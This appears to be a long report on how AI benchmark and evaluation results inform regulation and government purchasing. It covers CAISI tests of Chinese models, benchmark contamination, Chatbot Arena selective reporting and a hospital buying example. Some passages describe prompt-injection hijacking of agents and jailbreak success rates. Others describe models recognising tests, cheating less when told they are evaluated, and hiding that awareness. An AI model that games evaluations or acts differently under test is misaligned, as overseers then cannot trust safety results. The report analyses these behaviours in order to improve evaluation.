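METR's time horizon has spread much as the virology test has. The International AI Safety Report cites the trend, and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 included METR's assessment of that model. The EU's Code lists autonomy, long-term planning and automated AI research among the capabilities to consider, and METR's tests address all three more directly than MMLU does.

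The time horizon can't trigger every duty by itself. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as AI progress at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. A model could have a very long time horizon without doubling the rate of progress if people still had to choose the experiments or wait for computers to run them.

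METR therefore investigated from inside Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the resulting study claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at the company. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence for them. If a company includes a threshold like this in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California would have the same difficulty proving that the company had crossed it.

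### The case for early warnings

Developers and regulators have a good practical reason to rely on imperfect tests, which can be faster than trials. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and two companies released new models before it ended. The results, published in February 2026, covered models from the previous summer. A developer can run a set of questions on each new model before release. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, but it can reuse the human times it has already collected.

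Missing a real danger could also do more harm than raising a false alarm. If a false alarm leads a company to filter biology questions, the model will refuse some legitimate scientists, who will have to apply for access or look elsewhere. A missed danger could contribute to an epidemic. It therefore makes sense to add a filter even when the evidence is far too weak to justify banning a model, especially since the company can remove the filter later.

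But once all the leading models beat virologists on a test, a regulator can't use another high score to determine which of them needs stronger safeguards, or whether last year's safeguards were excessive. Developers then need harder tests and, at least occasionally, a larger laboratory trial with current models. Otherwise they will have no good evidence for deciding which safeguards to add or remove.

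## Test results in government purchasing of language models

Governments also buy language models for their own staff to use in jobs such as summarising case files and answering letters. A buyer can't tell from a general ranking whether a model will do such a job safely in the buyer's own organisation.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarks to tests of computer hardware, which helped governments compare vendors. Hardware scores carry over fairly well from one office to another because a processor performs much the same operations for everyone. But a language model that scores well in olympiad mathematics may still invent an entitlement when someone asks about housing benefit.

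### How practitioners use benchmark scores

In September 2024 Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the US, of whom eight worked in research, eight on products and three on policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed in what they did with the results.

In research, a higher score was usually enough. One team leader said a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy work also had to know whether the better model was good enough. A software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. A scientist who built safety tests for a company got "very nervous" when colleagues proposed doing so.

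Low scores influenced practitioners more than high ones. One engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, whereas a good result usually led to more testing. This approach is sensible for public buyers too, if the test is relevant to the job. Virginia's minimum score for police facial recognition gave high scores much more influence than these practitioners would have.

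The interviewees were most sceptical about safety-critical uses. A doctoral student working on medical benchmarks had found that multiple-choice questions poorly reflect how models perform in a clinic. Several people had built their own tests with subject experts, and one company had given up on automated tests and checked its model's output by hand.

The sample was small, and Hardy and colleagues found some participants through social media and personal recommendations. No participant was a purchasing officer, so the study mostly shows how people who know benchmarks well treat them.

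### The US government's tests of Chinese models

A buyer without a laboratory can use official test results. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models. Most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

CAISI published its first such evaluation in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

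The security results matter more to a buyer. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read while doing a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

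Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said CAISI's test results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That gives them too much weight, because they cover one Chinese company's models and are not evidence about, for example, a French model.

Later evaluations were less one-sided. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The table gives some of the scores, in percent except for the last row.

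| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the overall rating with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ and each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

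p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93 percent chance.

The gap is only six percentage points on science questions, much smaller than that comparison makes it look. The overall rating gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Summarising public comments on a proposed rule involves none of these, so the rating and the eight-month figure are of little use to an agency that wants a model for that task.

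### What CAISI's tests can and can't tell a buyer

The best feature of CAISI's tests is their use of secret questions. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 matched American models that were two months old. CAISI found a much larger gap, mainly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

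CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the first evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to check the tests for bias, but CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on that Chinese model, so a buyer who had concluded from the 2025 results that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

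Each cost finding depends on a single American model. In 2025 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek cost more than comparable American models, based on one that was 35 percent cheaper on average. The opposite finding in 2026 counts only tasks that both models solved.

Test settings also affect what a buyer can conclude. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the developer's online service might give different results, especially on security. It tested the safeguards of the American models with their companies' extra filters switched on. This comparison is fair for an agency that would download GLM-5.2 and add nothing, but an agency that would add its own filters should test the model with them. GLM-5.2 also scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics without a prompt supplied by its developer.

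Official results also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and it scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. NIST reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, later scored 32 percent. In a joint US and British test that simulated an attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged 28.5.

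### The proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contracts

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their 12 recommendations also included a plan to build American open-weight models, Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

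The chairs make little use of CAISI's scores in their opening argument. In the foreword to the report, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) mention NIST once, for its finding that the newest model from Zhipu (the earlier name of Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer) had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model so far. They rely much more on other grounds:

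- Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models.
- Chinese state support keeps prices low, which could make American companies dependent on the models.
- A company can rename and adapt a downloaded model, so its origin is hard to trace.
- The US spent billions of dollars removing Huawei equipment after ignoring early warnings, and could repeat the mistake.

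These grounds match the questions the chairs set out to answer. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cited the copying of American models when the investigation began in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists among its main subjects the models' origin, data and training, and the lack of cheap American alternatives.

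The NIST finding is sound evidence of a danger, but a purchasing ban would do little to reduce it, because hackers can download Zhipu's model whether or not federal contractors use it. Results on hijacking are more relevant to contractors, since a hijacked agent could leak government data.

A better argument for the ban is that tests can miss problems. The report's fifth finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A tester who didn't think to combine code with politics would have missed this. If ordinary evaluations do miss such problems, a good score from CAISI should not be enough to clear a Chinese model for sensitive work.

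The same worry applies to any model whose training a buyer can't inspect, including American ones, so the case for treating Chinese models differently depends on the chairs' claims about the Chinese state. Test results can't settle those claims, but they can help decide exceptions, since the chairs propose a narrow waiver process and want the government to test Chinese models systematically.

A ban would have drawbacks. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses to other models almost immediately. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance argues companies across the economy benefit from the low cost of open-weight models.

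A ban would also be hard to enforce. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer discovered it. An agency could buy such a product and look up CAISI's results for the wrong model. The chairs' proposal that vendors list the AI components of their products would therefore help buyers even without a ban.

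In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), citing spying and theft but no test scores. His No Adversarial AI Act, which has not passed, would extend the ban to all models from foreign adversaries. Agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office for exceptions, according to MeriTalk.

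### The federal rule on political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

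In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into contracts, collect vendor documents such as a summary of the model's training and known limits, and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, but the guidance doesn't specify a test or a passing score.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many federal purchases, has been drafting a contract clause for language models. *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported in July that contractors thought the second draft was better than the first but wanted more changes. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) found that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected in August,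 partly because of the neutrality principles and partly because the clause might exclude open-source AI.

No accepted test measures what the order requires, and the closest candidates come from developers. In late 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it, and scores whether the model helps equally well with both. OpenAI described its own political bias test at about the same time.

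A paired test can reveal that a model writes three careful paragraphs for one party and refuses the other. It is a poor measure of truth-seeking, because sometimes one side's claim is false, and a model that treats both requests alike may then mislead someone. A buyer would also need a test of factual accuracy and a rule for what to do when the two results conflict. The order also prohibits intentional bias, but a model's answers can't show whether its developer intended the bias.

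CAISI's test of political slant covers only the views of the Chinese Communist Party. NIST reported that on this test, answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An agency that tested the model only in English could therefore underestimate its slant when using it to summarise Chinese news.

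Because there is no agreed measure, an official can reject almost any model for an answer that looks partisan, or accept almost any model because its vendor supplied the right documents. Vendors therefore have good reason to object to the order's vagueness, whatever they think of its aims.

### Agencies' own tests and AILuminate

Federal budget office guidance from April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its mistakes could seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights. The tests must reflect how the AI will perform in practice. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model can still send it questions and check the answers.

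In January 2025, the Defense Department reported on a programme in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They found over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The testers knew the work, and military hospitals might really use models for these tasks. But a buyer cannot calculate an error rate from the 800 findings without knowing how many answers the testers checked, and would also need to know how serious each problem was.

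Among civilian agencies, GSA runs USAi, a service launched in August 2025 that lets agencies try models from several companies before choosing one. The service makes trials cheap, but each agency still has to supply realistic tasks and people who can recognise a wrong answer.

A small agency may have neither, which makes a common test attractive. One candidate is AILuminate, which the industry and research consortium MLCommons released in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and hate, and other language models judge whether each answer is acceptable. MLCommons then gives the chatbot one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". It keeps the prompts for official tests secret.

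In AILuminate, a "good" grade means that a system gives unacceptable answers about as often as a reference set of small, openly available models. So, like other benchmarks, it mostly compares systems with each other, although the top grade requires fewer than 1 unacceptable answer in 1,000. The original test also used only single prompts, so it could miss problems that can develop gradually in real conversations.

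A city buying a public chatbot would have good reason to reject a product with a poor AILuminate grade. A high grade would show that the chatbot seldom helps people with crimes or self-harm, but not whether it gives the right deadline for a parking appeal. Some of the benchmark's hazard categories are also poorly suited to specialist work. AILuminate treats medical and legal advice as risky, so a cautious answer that earns a good grade could be useless to a doctor.

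### Buyers who can't judge what they buy

A good test result doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know to ask for it. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four UK regulators, held workshops with 23 vendors and buyers of algorithmic systems in autumn 2022. *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, a critical commentary on the forum's report, quotes its finding that buyers "can lack the technical expertise to effectively scrutinise" what they are buying.

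Some buyers could not tell that a product contained an algorithm. Vendors complained that competitors quoted whichever measure made them look best, and not all buyers knew which measures mattered for their purchase. The industry had no common measures, so two vendors could both report impressive results that nobody could compare. Vendors also withheld details to protect trade secrets, and an inexperienced buyer may not notice what is missing.

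The sample was small, at 23 people, and the forum did not say how many of the buyers were public bodies. But these problems are probably at least as bad in the public sector, where specialists are scarce.

Buyers who lack the skill to interpret test results give some too much weight and others too little. For example, a council may accept a vendor's claim that its system is "95 percent accurate" without asking which cases the vendor tested. If they were easy cases, the council gives that figure too much weight and the error rate on hard cases too little, even if the vendor had measured that error rate and would have shared it on request.

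The commentary proposes an independent authority that would approve public AI projects until buyers have enough expertise of their own. The authority would help a small council, but it would need the same scarce specialists and could delay useful projects. Sharing test questions and results among similar buyers would be a cheaper first step.

### A worked example: a hospital buys a summarising tool

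Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened and which medicines to continue. A hospital doctor will check each draft. The hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year. A review of old letters found a serious error, such as a missing allergy, in 0.6 percent of them, or about 120 letters a year.

The vendor reports that its model ranks near the top of a general leaderboard, scores 95 percent on a medical exam and has a high AILuminate grade. None of these results should count in favour of buying it, because none measures whether the model leaves an allergy out of a letter. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, all of which were less accurate than their test scores had suggested. Very low scores would still be a reason to drop the product early.

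The hospital should first ask for a test on its own past records, using the exact model version, prompt and software it would buy. Clinicians check each draft against the full record without knowing whether the model or a doctor wrote the draft. Suppose they find 10 serious errors in 500 of the model's drafts, a rate of 2 percent. That is worse than the doctors' rate of 0.6 percent, but a doctor will correct some of the model's errors.

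Purchasers should next ask how many errors doctors catch in the model's drafts. The hospital can test this by planting known mistakes in some drafts, having doctors review them during a normal shift, and correcting any remaining errors before the drafts reach patients.

| Errors that doctors catch | Serious errors left per year |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 160 |
| 70 percent | 120 |
| 80 percent | 80 |

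The tool reduces errors only if doctors catch more than 70 percent of the errors in its drafts. Tired doctors who have seen a hundred good drafts may well catch fewer, so the hospital should measure the share they catch again after a few months. No public benchmark can provide that share, because it depends on the hospital's own staff.

The test of 500 drafts is also too small. With 10 errors, the true error rate could be from about 1 to 3.6 percent. At 3.6 percent, even doctors who catch 80 percent of errors would miss 144 a year. If the hospital checked 2,000 drafts and found 40 errors, the upper limit would fall to about 2.7 percent. At that rate, doctors would miss 108 a year, just below the present 120. Checking 2,000 drafts at ten minutes each would take over 300 hours of clinicians' time, but several hospitals could share the work if their records are similar.

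Some official tests would be useful to a hospital buying a language model tool. If the tool can read referral letters from outside the hospital and send messages, the hospital should ask for results from a hijacking test like CAISI's, run on the complete product. It should also ask for error rates for patients whose notes are long or partly in another language, since an average could hide them. If the tool will only draft text for a doctor, the hospital can give little weight to whether the model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

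An ambulance service that wanted a model to help rank emergency calls would need stricter evidence, because a call handler has seconds to notice a mistake. It should ask how often the model gives cardiac arrests a low priority when tested on recordings of real calls with panicking callers and bad phone lines. It could then run the model alongside its staff for several months, recording the model's answers without acting on them.

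Both buyers should put the tests into the contract. The vendor would have to announce any change of model in advance, and the buyer could rerun the tests and refuse the new version if it did worse.

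## What happens to a score once a decision depends on it

A hospital that writes its tests into a contract gives the vendor a strong reason to do well on them. The vendor can improve the product, or it can find a way to raise the score without improving the product. Premise 5, that a score stays informative once a decision depends on it, holds only if improving the product is easier.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

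A statistical relation between interest rates and the money supply broke down after the Bank of England began relying on it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made the general claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this claim near its start.

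Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. The link between a benchmark score and good work is one such regularity. The popular version of his observation, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is more absolute. Goodhart described only a tendency, so some tests could resist it.

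Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued more broadly in the same decade that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. The activity being measured can get worse, along with the measure. California's disengagement reports, for example, gave companies a reason to make their test drives more dangerous.

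Scores can lose their meaning in at least four ways. Developers can train a system on the test or choose which results to publish, systems can behave differently during a test, and tests can become too easy.

### Training on the test: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real bug reports in public software projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. It passes if the fixed code passes tests the model has not seen. To assemble the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. AI developers widely reported scores on it when they released new models.

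In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one reason, meaning that test problems or answers had appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI used one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

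The other reason was faulty marking. Engineers checked 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of them. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required details or features the description didn't mention. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were therefore faulty, so a model that had never seen the answers was unlikely to score above 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent.

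GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning contained information about a later version of the software. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, but a buyer comparing two models a few points apart might have been comparing how much of the test each had memorised. OpenAI has an interest in which tests its competitors report, but its evidence also counts against its own model.

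Two months later, CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified to evaluate DeepSeek V4. The four models' scores differed by at most 8 percentage points on that test, but by up to 37 points on PortBench, CAISI's private test. The gap may be wider because PortBench is harder, but a buyer who looked only at the public test would have seen little difference between the models.

### Choosing which results to publish: Chatbot Arena

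On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model, much as a chess player's rating is calculated from wins and losses.

Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million of these contests, which covered 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few companies had tested several unreleased versions at once and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had 10. The study found no unreleased versions from academic laboratories.

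Trying many versions raises the best score even if none is really better than the others. If the measured scores of N versions vary around the same average μ with standard deviation σ, the expected best score is μ + c(N) × σ, where c(N) grows with N. The middle column of the table assumes normally distributed scores and a σ of 10 points. The last column is for the earlier hypothetical face recognition system, which really detects 97.5 percent of people and needs 98 percent to pass. It assumes a new set of 1,000 images for each attempt.

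| Versions or attempts | Expected gain in best score | Chance of passing at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 18% |
| 3 | 8 points | 45% |
| 10 | 15 points | 86% |
| 27 | 20 points | over 99% |

How much companies gained on Chatbot Arena by testing several versions of a model depends on how widely the versions' scores actually vary. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which can't both come from the same spread of scores. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer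 could submit several versions.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the competing developer Cohere, also tried the method. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose the better of two noisy scores can still publish a higher one.

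LMArena is probably right that the gain from luck is small and temporary, but new votes do not remove real differences between versions. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, but it is good for buyers only if they want the same things as the people who vote on the site. Simon Willison, a software developer, complained that LMArena's first replies did not address the central point, which is that companies could enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the highest scorer.

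A company can also pick a different version of its model for each test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". A buyer who added up the best scores would then be judging a mix of versions that the company doesn't sell as one product.

### Systems that behave differently when tested: Volkswagen and language models

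Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case from a regulated industry. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where they ran each car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected this test from inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

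The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they were almost useless for predicting emissions on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered this by driving cars with portable measuring equipment on board, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to treat tests differently, but a language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it, because its training includes many tasks that resemble tests. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

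The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often the model's behaviour changed, because a model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual. But testers can't assume that the model treated the situation as real, so they need separate evidence that it would behave the same way in actual use.

Evidence on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a test that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

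In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its score substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. The models that most often stated the wrong purpose had the largest gaps.

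A regulator therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Testers also can't reliably detect it by reading what the model writes. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time in AISI's tests but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Developers could help by publishing how much test awareness changes a model's results. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 gave 43 percent of transcripts a high score for test awareness. By the audit's definition, a high score means that the awareness shaped some substantive choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. Without that information, a good result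 is weak evidence about how the model will behave in use, though a bad result still shows that it can misbehave.

### Tests that become too easy

When researchers introduced the original SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model solved about 2 percent of its problems. Just over two years later, the best score on 500 problems selected from it was close to the 84 percent ceiling. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

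OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 percent, so a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least 75 or so broken tasks. Some broken tasks have checks so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Others require things the instructions omit, and a model might pass those by guessing well or by having memorized the original code.

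Laws change more slowly than the tests they cite. Virginia's police statute still named the Face Recognition Vendor Test when its rule expired in July 2026, three years after NIST had renamed the test. This probably did little harm, because NIST kept publishing the same kind of results under the new name.

A test is harder to replace once a decision depends on its scores. The EU set its 2020 target for carbon dioxide from new cars using an old laboratory test, then began replacing that test in 2017 with a more realistic one that usually gave higher readings. Officials had to convert the new measurements back to the old scale to apply the target. Carmakers also had a reason to record high emissions on the new test, because their 2021 results would be the starting point for later cuts. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some were inflating their figures.

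Near-perfect scores are a problem only for some decisions. If every car passes a brake test, a buyer can't use the test to find the best brakes, but the test still keeps bad brakes off the road. Virginia's 98 percent rule worked this way on border photographs.

### What the counter-measures cost

Keeping the test data secret is the most direct defence against memorised answers. NIST has run its continuous face recognition test since 2017, and vendors advertise their results, so they have a strong incentive to game it. Yet in the October 2026 results for border photographs, the median algorithm missed about 17 times as many true matches as the best one, so the test still separates good software from mediocre software. This is probably due in large part to the hidden images and the limit of one entry every four months, which restricts trial and error. Face recognition also suits secret testing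 because NIST can compare millions of pairs of photographs without writing new questions.

Test questions are harder to hide from language model developers than from face recognition companies. NIST runs those companies' software on its own computers, but most leading language models run on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the developer the questions. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every question sent to those models. A tester can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions or, if the developer allows it, run the model on its own computers.

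Such promises need to be public and in writing. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then advertised a model's score on it. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and that it had agreed with the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, to keep their partnership secret until the model's release. Outsiders therefore had no way to know that the promise was necessary, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

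Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can inspect SWE-bench Verified's problems and reproduce much of OpenAI's criticism, but they must trust whoever holds a secret test. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose keeping the current questions secret but publishing who wrote them, how the testers check for contamination and when they retire old questions.

Selective reporting needs a different remedy. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three unreleased versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. That limit is generous, since testing 10 versions already gives about two thirds of the expected gain from testing 50. Publishing every score could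 discourage companies from testing unfinished products, when faults are easiest to fix. It also works only if the organisation running the test sees every attempt. A company can try a public benchmark a thousand times on its own computers, so a regulator would have to require a log of attempts.

Testing products in use makes it much harder to prepare a special version for the test. The EU added road tests for car emissions in 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because hills, weather and portable equipment make the readings less precise. Sampling real conversations with a language model would also raise privacy problems, and the samples are available only after people start using the model. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the gap between safety tests and real use.

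An unannounced test before purchase avoids some of these problems. The ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition service cheaply and without warning, but Amazon then disputed the settings it had used. A regulator could avoid such a dispute by requiring vendors to declare their recommended settings in advance.

New tests take a lot of skilled labour. SWE-bench Verified required three reviews of each of 1,699 problems, over 5,000 in total, and OpenAI abandoned the benchmark after 18 months. To check its replacement, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspicious tasks, another 1,430 reviews. Results from a new test also can't be compared with those of earlier products unless testers run some products on both tests.

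### Is expert judgement the limit?

*The Benchmark Ceiling* makes a general argument from costs like these. Esposito and Zhang write a score as:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the system's real quality, ξ is systematic error (such as the effect of memorised answers), ε is random noise and B is the test's validity. Each question adds to B according to how well it separates the best systems. It adds most when its difficulty is close to what those systems can manage, and it adds less the more it has leaked to developers. As systems improve, easy questions stop adding to B and the testers need harder ones, which only a few experts can write.

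Esposito and Zhang conclude that good evaluation depends on scarce human judgement, and that private companies will pay for too little of it because most of the benefit goes to others. They support the claim of scarcity with pay data for over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and benefits from the idea that they are indispensable. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for professionals doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter. The data show that difficult work pays better, but not that a shortage of experts makes tests fail.

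SWE-bench partly supports the argument. Its problems were easy to collect from existing bug reports, but finding out which were unfair took thousands of expert reviews. AI is making some of this work easier, though. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a process in which AI agents assisted and a researcher made the final decision identified 200 broken tasks, while the engineers identified 249. OpenAI says such checks used to be impractical on this scale.

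The argument fits the other cases less well. Chatbot Arena's trouble came from its publication rules, which more experts would not have changed. The US emissions test needed to include driving on real roads rather than harder questions. NIST's face recognition test has stayed informative using photographs whose correct answers come from government records, so its scarce resource is access to those records.

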